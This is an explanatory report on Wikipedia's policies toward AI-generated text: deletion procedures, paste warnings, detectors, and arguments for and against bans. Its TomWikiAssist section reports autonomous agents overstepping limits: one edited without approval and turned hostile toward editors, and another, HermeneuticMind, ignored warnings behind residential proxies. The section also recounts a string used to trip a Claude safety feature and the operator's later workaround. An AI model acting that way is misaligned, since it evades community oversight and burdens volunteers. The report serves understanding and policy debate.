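This is why edits from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, are in practice exempt. Few people used earlier language models such as GPT-3 to write articles, so the guideline treats older edits as very unlikely to be AI-generated. If someone joined in 2015 and started using a chatbot in 2024, editors first have to work out when the change happened. They can then remove matching contributions from that point on, but should keep the earlier nine years of work.

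In existing articles, editors can revert the person's changes without reviewing them. If the person is the only significant contributor to an article, they can instead start a special deletion process called LLMPROD:

1. An editor puts a deletion notice at the top of the article. The edit summary should link to the guideline and to the discussion that justifies the removal, and invite others to take responsibility for the text.
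2. The notice stays up for five days, during which anyone can object.
3. If nobody has removed the notice, an uninvolved administrator checks that the case meets the requirements and then deletes the article.

Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, anyone who objects to removing text must review all of it and its sources, and rewrite whatever breaks the rules. If the article has already been deleted, they can ask for it back, provided they do the same review soon afterwards. Editors can also propose the same article for deletion more than once, which the ordinary proposal process doesn't allow.

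The procedure moves those 100 hours of checking from the people who want to remove the articles to the people who want to keep them. It will also delete some good articles. If ten of the 60 were sound but nobody looked at them during the five days, readers would lose all ten, at least until somebody asked for them back. That is a serious drawback for obscure topics, where few people are watching. Without the procedure, though, the 50 bad articles could stay up for years.

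### Edit filters and the paste warning

All these rules apply after someone has published the text or submitted it for review. Wikipedia's edit filters can act earlier. An edit filter is software that compares each edit with a set of conditions and can log or block edits that match. English Wikipedia introduced a filter for possible AI-generated text on 5 December 2025, and one for citations that may have come from an AI tool on 16 September 2026.

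In March 2025, editors discussed web addresses ending in a code that names chatgpt.com as the site where the link was found. The code is good evidence that the link came from ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT wrote the sentence beside it. The person who added the link may have asked the chatbot for sources, read them and written the paragraph unaided, which the rules allow.

The paste warning relies on a similar kind of trace, the hidden formatting code that people often copy along with the words when they copy an answer from the website of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, Foundation staff examined this code in November 2024 and decided it was likely to change too often to be useful. They later reconsidered, and in the Phabricator task *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check* they accept that the warning will sometimes fail to appear, but think it worthwhile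 for alerting experienced volunteers and making newcomers pause.

The warning became standard in English Wikipedia's visual editor on 24 September 2026 and in the other language editions on 8 October. People who see it can remove the pasted text or keep it. The check shouldn't flag someone just for writing like a chatbot, because it reads the hidden code and ignores the style. But an editor who has a chatbot correct the punctuation in their own paragraph, which is permitted, and pastes it back may see the same warning as someone pasting a whole generated article.

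Volunteers who tried a prototype found other gaps. The prototype caught several paragraphs copied from Claude and Gemini, but on a phone it missed text pasted from the clipboard in the usual way. It also missed text copied with the "copy" buttons in ChatGPT and Claude, though it caught the same text when the tester selected it by hand. After a long paste on a phone, the warning could appear above the visible part of the page. The developers may have fixed some of this before release. Pasting through a plain-text program would presumably remove the hidden code, so the warning is better suited to people acting in good faith than to those hiding their AI use.

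### TomWikiAssist

An AI agent that edits on its own might never paste anything into the visual editor. In the first week of March 2026, before the ban, an account called TomWikiAssist started editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several articles, including "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes "Long Bets" as a competent summary that might have passed a casual review. New page patrollers recognized the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

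The account replied that it was operated by an AI agent built with Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act without step-by-step instructions. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent's creator, Bryan Jacobs, had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the account went quiet. Another editor blocked the account. Gizmodo reports that the block was for running bot scripts without approval. According to a later post on the agent's own blog, it had not applied for approval.

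A few days after the block, the editor who had imposed it asked on the account's talk page what the agent was for. The reply included the supposed operator's name, which raised a problem under Wikipedia's strict rule against revealing people's identities. Somebody posted the string again, but this time it didn't work. An editor found evidence in public code records that the operator had changed the program in the meantime. The account then accused editors of incivility and harassment, and lost access to its talk page. More posts about the dispute appeared on the agent's blog.

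TomWikiAssist did little damage to articles, and the existing rules were enough to stop it. The agent had created articles from scratch, which violated the November 2025 guideline, and nobody had approved it as a bot. But the case was easy because the account disclosed that it was an agent. Wikipedia's rules on bot-like editing mostly concern speed and volume, and an agent can edit as slowly as a person. On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was making LLM-generated edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary home connections. Editors blocked that account too.

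Editors couldn't be certain whether TomWikiAssist was an agent or a person pretending to be one, but one editor pointed out that this made no difference to what they should do. Lebleu is more concerned about scale, because an agent can run "24 hours per day" and so disrupt far more articles than a person with a chatbot.

### Taking a suspect article through the rules

In a hypothetical case set in November 2026, someone with about 200 previous edits publishes a 900-word article with 12 references on a small-town museum. A patroller thinks it reads like chatbot writing, and an AI detector gives it a score of 97%.

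The patroller starts with G15, looking for text addressed to a chatbot's user, impossible references and the other listed signs. Suppose she finds none, and all 12 sources exist. She opens three of them and finds that two don't contain the claims they are cited for. She can remove those claims immediately, whoever wrote them. Then she asks the author how they wrote the article, and her next step depends on what she learns.

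| What the patroller learns | What the rules allow | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One reference is to a book that doesn't exist | Speedy deletion under G15, if it is an unambiguous sign of LLM text | An administrator deletes the page without a discussion |
| The author says a chatbot wrote it, and the museum is notable | A move to draft, if someone is likely to rewrite it | The author or another editor replaces the text |
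| The author says a chatbot wrote it, and nobody wants to rewrite it | Proposed deletion or a deletion discussion | Editors probably delete it |
| The author translated it with an LLM | The translation exception | It stays if the author knows the language and corrects the sourcing |
| The author wrote it and used a chatbot only for punctuation | The copyediting exception | It stays, without the unsupported claims |
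| The author doesn't reply and has created 30 similar articles | A noticeboard case, then possibly presumptive removal | Editors revert the additions and propose the articles for deletion |

In the last row, the author's silence doesn't prove anything. Editors at the noticeboard would compare the articles, check more sources and look at when the author's style or pace of editing changed. If they agreed that the articles were very likely AI-generated, each could be deleted after five days unless somebody took responsibility for it.

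The detector's 97% helped the patroller decide where to look, but it doesn't justify speedy deletion. The Signs of AI writing page tells editors not to rely solely on detectors because they make too many mistakes. Even a perfect detector could establish only that an LLM had worded the article, not whether the author had translated it under the exception and checked every source.

A mistake is also harder to correct after speedy deletion. In a deletion discussion, the author has about a week to explain how they wrote the article and quote the passages that support it, and other editors can read the page and judge for themselves. Once an administrator has deleted the page, ordinary editors can't see it.

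## Does a ban protect reliability better than permission with limits?

Nobody has measured whether banning AI text makes Wikipedia's articles more accurate. Wiki Education's experience suggests that training, warnings and quick removal together keep most AI text out of articles, but it doesn't show how much a rule achieves by itself. Editors have therefore had to rely mostly on argument, and language editions have reached different decisions. A ban is probably safer where reviewers already can't keep up, though it also keeps out some sound articles.

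### Banning AI text

Quartz reports that Lebleu, who proposed English Wikipedia's ban, told 404 Media that LLM cases were overwhelming editors. Wiki Education has told its participants since mid-2025 never to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia. Both worry about text that looks fine until someone checks its sources. Some supporters of banning AI from German Wikipedia also thought "By humans, for humans" could serve as a seal of quality, according to heise online's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban*. That reason doesn't depend on how often chatbots are wrong.

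The usual objection to a ban is that nobody can enforce it. One German voter called the proposal "well-intentioned" but unenforceable without detection methods and procedures. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) supports this with tests on published research abstracts. Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of abstracts that had only light AI edits, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%. But after "humanization", which disguises AI text, more than 96% of AI-labeled rewrites got past both detectors. If the same happened on Wikipedia, a detector would flag much permitted copyediting and miss most deliberately disguised AI text.

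Supporters of a ban can reply that most people who paste chatbot text aren't hiding it. Wiki Education thinks many casual contributors don't know that the text is unreliable, and some of its participants reverted their own edits after receiving a warning by email. A clear rule can persuade such people without anyone having to prove that a chatbot wrote the text.

A ban does much less against people who mean harm. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) describes a demonstration at the 2025 Wikimania conference in which ChatGPT rewrote the English article on Russia's invasion of Ukraine to blame Ukraine for the war. Someone willing to break Wikipedia's neutrality rule in this way would presumably ignore a ban on AI too.

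### Permission with disclosure

Another option is to allow AI text if the editor reviews it and discloses how they made it. In 2023, the online magazine Slate argued for embracing AI with transparency and human supervision, and cited longtime Wikipedians who worried about a "knee-jerk resistance to change". Disclosure would show reviewers which edits to check and let researchers count AI edits without a detector.

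Disclosure rules can penalize honest editors. Suppose reviewers check every edit labeled as AI-assisted but only one in ten of the others. A careless editor can then cut the chance of a check on an AI-assisted edit from 100% to 10% by not labeling it. The community could respond by treating mistakes in labeled edits leniently and hidden AI use severely, but editors would then have to prove that somebody hid their AI use, which is as hard as enforcing a ban.

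### Approved tools that label their own edits

A tool that automatically tags every edit made with it avoids much of this problem, because editors don't have to decide whether to disclose that they used it. Song and colleagues argue that three conditions helped Korean Wikipedia learn from WikiVault, its LLM translation tool. The tool came from within the community, its makers limited access, and everyone could see from its tags what it was doing before they agreed on a daily limit.

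This argument comes partly from people connected to the tool. One of the paper's authors appears to have built WikiVault, since his email address matches the username Wikimedia Deutschland gives for its inventor. Editors can also bypass the tag, and a tool can't stop them from using ChatGPT in another window. WikiVault's supporters could answer that editors have less reason to hide their AI use if they have a permitted option, though nobody has tested this.

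Song and colleagues raise a longer-term concern about WikiVault. Its users were mostly veterans who had learned to judge articles by doing the kind of work the tool now does for them. It is unclear how newcomers who start with the tool will gain that experience.

### Judging the text, whatever wrote it

German opponents of the ban argued that the quality of the result should count, not how someone produced it. This view fits the verifiability policy, which applies no matter who wrote the sentence. A quality standard also covers mistakes that a ban on AI text doesn't address, such as the outdated information that reporters found on at least 20% of the pages they sampled.

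But checking quality takes far longer than generating text, so this approach fails if volunteers have to do all the checking. One solution is to make the writer do it, as Wiki Education does by letting flagged text return only if the writer can quote the source passage behind each claim. The detector only determines whom to ask, so a false alarm means some extra work for the writer rather than permanent rejection.

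This is the fairest of the arrangements, but it is easier to run in a class, where students have an instructor and usually a grade at stake. An anonymous newcomer can ignore the question.

### How the choice depends on reviewers' time

Whether a ban or a tagged tool protects reliability better depends on how many people the ban deters, how often reviewers recognize undisclosed AI drafts, and how many tagged articles they have time to check. In an invented example, 100 people each want to publish an AI-drafted article, and 60 of the drafts are bad. Under a ban, 70 people give up. The other 30 publish without saying how they wrote their articles, and reviewers recognize and delete half of those, good or bad. With a tool that tags articles as AI-drafted, all 100 people publish, and reviewers delete the bad articles among those they have time to check.

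| | Bad articles left | Sound articles left |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 9 | 6 |
| Tagged tool, reviewers check 80 | 12 | 40 |
| Tagged tool, reviewers check 40 | 36 | 40 |

Reviewers would have to check 85 of the 100 articles for the tagged tool to leave as few bad ones as the ban. Korean Wikipedia's backlog suggests that even a community with a well-designed tool may not manage that. The ban also loses 34 of the 40 sound articles, although in reality some of the people who gave up would write an article by hand.

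With better models, a ban would keep out more sound articles. If only 20 of the 100 drafts were bad, the ban would leave three bad articles and 12 sound ones. The tagged tool, with 40 articles checked, would leave 12 bad and 80 sound. Readers would still see fewer bad articles under the ban, but they would also have 68 fewer sound ones.

### What happened in Wiki Education's classes

In autumn 2025, Wiki Education introduced a training module and videos on AI and started running participants' edits through Pangram almost as they made them. People whose text it flagged got an automatic email. Staff, instructors and other Wikipedians reverted AI text in live articles.

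Wiki Education had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to articles that autumn, based on the trend in earlier terms, but only 5% triggered an alert in a live article. Of the 6,357 new editors it supported, 217 (3%) had more than one alert of any kind. Wiki Education thinks the early warnings prevented later AI use, which is plausible. But it doesn't say how many people had exactly one alert, so readers can't tell how often a first warning was enough.

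The 25% is a forecast, and Wiki Education hasn't published the calculation behind it. If AI use was going to level off below 25% anyway, the interventions reduced it by less than the full gap between 25% and 5%. Some participants may also have learned to reword chatbot text until Pangram no longer flagged it.

In the organization's program for university students, the flagged share of content had fallen to just above 10% by the first half of 2026. This doesn't mean that AI use doubled after the autumn. The 5% is a share of people and counts only live articles, whereas the 10% is a share of content, and most of the flags were in sandboxes. If 20 students out of 100 generated half of their practice writing but kept it all out of live articles, 10% of the content would be AI-written but no student would have an alert in a live article. (This assumes that they all write the same amount.)

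Neither figure isolates the effect of a rule, because Wiki Education introduced its guidance, emails, monitoring and removals at about the same time. English Wikipedia's ban can't have caused the autumn result either, because it came later, in March 2026. In an end-of-term survey, 87% of the faculty who had received alerts rated them somewhat or very useful, but those ratings don't measure what effect the alerts had.

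The site-wide fall in Lebleu's estimate in early 2026 is similarly hard to attribute to the ban. The ban passed only on 20 March, so much of that period may have come before it. A narrower guideline and an edit filter were already in place, and there was no comparison group without a ban.

Wiki Education could run a better test by randomly giving some classes the training alone and others the training plus live alerts. Staff who didn't know which class an article came from would then check its citations. That would measure how the alerts affect accuracy, as well as how much text Pangram flags.

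### What bans did on Stack Exchange

The best comparison of communities with and without a ban comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Eighteen of its communities had banned AI-generated answers by April 2023. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) matched these communities with similar ones that had no ban and compared how the two groups changed.

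After a ban, people posted 13% more questions, but the share of questions that got an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The number of answers per question didn't change. Ma and colleagues found that questions increased mainly where LLMs were less reliable and people valued social contact, while answers slowed down where LLMs were good. People also wrote longer and more personal posts, which may partly explain why answers took longer.

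These are measures of participation. An accepted answer can still be wrong, because acceptance only means that the person who asked was happy with it. The evidence is also mixed. The paper cites earlier research, mostly on the programming site Stack Overflow, that found fewer questions as well as fewer answers after a ban. Wikipedia also works differently, because its readers don't post a question and wait. Still, the slower answers are an example of what a community can lose when it bans a tool that does some jobs well.

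### German Wikipedia's broader ban

German Wikipedia banned LLM-written text about a month before English Wikipedia did. The vote ended on 15 February 2026 with 208 (65.8%) in favor and 108 against. Opponents had argued that such a far-reaching decision needed a two-thirds majority, which the proposal would have reached if three people who voted against it had supported it.

English Wikipedia requires fairly strong consensus, so it might well have rejected a proposal that a third of participants opposed. In *Failed comprehensiveness, successful minimalism*, Froneman (2026) argues that broad proposals fail there because each extra provision gives people something else to disagree about. She calls this the "comprehensiveness trap". German Wikipedia adopted a broad set of rules in one vote, which suggests that the trap depends partly on how a community makes decisions.

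The two bans have similar exceptions. German editors may use AI for research, for spelling and grammar, and for translations they fully check. But according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), the German ban, unlike the English one, also covers all discussion pages, which even some supporters considered excessive. The German rules ban tools that edit without a person reviewing each change. Repeat offenders can be blocked permanently, but only on very clear evidence.

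German Wikipedia also excludes recognizably AI-generated texts as sources. This could help against AI-written news sites, whose errors an ordinary citation check doesn't catch. The rule is harder to apply to research papers, because many reputable journals let authors use LLMs if they disclose it. Before the vote closed, heise online reported that the proposal would exclude such journals. If editors apply it that way, they would reject papers whose authors disclosed using an LLM and accept papers whose authors used one without disclosing it.

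A Wikipedia edition with few articles has more to gain from AI drafts than German Wikipedia does, but it usually has fewer people to check them. The Greenlandic edition, which has since closed, had almost no one to do this. Wikimedia Deutschland reports that Pavanaja, a member of the small Wikipedia in Kannada, a South Indian language, recommends creating articles with AI and calls it a "game changer". He also warns that checking the facts takes a lot of time, and wants people to curate and reference every article.

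### The Foundation's strategy and the summaries it halted

The Wikimedia Foundation published an AI strategy in April 2025 under the slogan "humans first". In *Our new AI strategy puts Wikipedia's humans first*, Chris Albon and Leila Zia, who lead its AI and research work, recall answering "We're not" to a question about when AI would replace Wikipedia's human-curated knowledge.

The Wikimedia Foundation's strategy uses AI to help volunteers with moderation and translation, and to help newcomers get started. It doesn't permanently rule out generated content. The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate, and onboard newcomers* reports that the Foundation thought investing heavily in new content before moderation would overwhelm editors, but added that this balance "might well shift in time". Data Phoenix describes two options that the Foundation rejected. One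 was to keep using AI only incidentally, which the Foundation feared would make Wikipedia less relevant and leave editors with too much convincing AI text to deal with. The other was to focus on generating knowledge with AI, which risked errors and bias and could discourage volunteers.

About a month later, the Foundation got into a dispute with those volunteers. On 2 June 2025 it announced a trial of "Simple Article Summaries", which would put an AI-generated summary at the top of articles on the mobile site. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the trial would last two weeks, that readers had to opt in, and that the summaries came from Cohere's open-weight model Aya. The summaries were meant to make complex articles easier for people with different reading levels.

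Dozens of editors objected at once to the Wikimedia Foundation's trial of AI-generated summaries. One predicted "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*. Another, whom ITC.ua quotes, complained that the Foundation was giving "one single editor" a platform at the top of every article that nobody else could control. The Foundation paused the trial within days, which Lee (2025) calls a "mea culpa" in *Wikimedia pauses AI summaries trial after backlash*.

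The second editor's complaint was about who decides, so a more accurate model wouldn't have resolved it. The Foundation handles the software and volunteers write the articles, but an AI summary is both software and article content. The Foundation said the trial was partly meant to work out how the community should moderate such summaries. Both sides wanted people in charge, but the editors wanted a say before any reader saw a summary.

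WikiVault also launched without a community debate, but a Korean editor built it and anyone could correct its output. Those two facts probably explain its friendlier reception better than any difference in the technology.

### Jimmy Wales and the argument from better models

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wants AI to advise editors but not to write. In July 2025 he suggested on his talk page that an LLM could help review new articles, and described using ChatGPT for this. Editors replied that ChatGPT's answer was full of mistakes, according to 404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI*. The headline quotes their verdict, the "antithesis of Wikipedia".

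He has since described an experiment in which AI compares short articles with their sources to find missing information and unsupported statements. "It turns out, it's pretty good at that," he says in BBC Science Focus' *How AI could soon be used by Wikipedia, according to its founder*. That is one person's impression, and the volunteers' citation checkers raise many false alarms. He also imagines an AI that constantly scans Wikipedia for a particular kind of bias, such as bias in biographies of women, and points people to articles that may need attention.

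On 22 June 2026, Wales told the news agency AFP that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough". He said newer models hallucinate less but the problem was still "very, very bad". *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he thought AI agents could instead alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. Wales sits on the Foundation's board, but English Wikipedia's editors had already made their own decision in March.

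Critics of a ban expect better models to make it obsolete, and Wales has partly agreed. The Decoder's *Wikipedia isn't yet ready to rely on AI for its text* reports an earlier interview in which he said that AI-written entries were closer than he would have thought two years before. When BBC Science Focus asked him whether AI might draft articles, he said "I wouldn't say absolutely never", but not in the short run. He gave no error rates, and evidence on one narrow subject already counts against his short-term doubts. In 2024, WikiCrow's gene articles had about half as many unsupported citations as Wikipedia's.

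Supporters of a ban can reply that editors can change it when the evidence changes. But relaxing a rule also takes consensus, and people could disagree about every new exception. Editors could make this easier by agreeing in advance what would change their minds, such as a blind test in which AI drafts on ordinary topics failed verification no more often than newcomers' articles. That result might satisfy people who support the ban because of hallucinations, but it wouldn't satisfy those who want an encyclopedia written "by humans, for humans", because they would object to an AI-written article even if every citation were correct.
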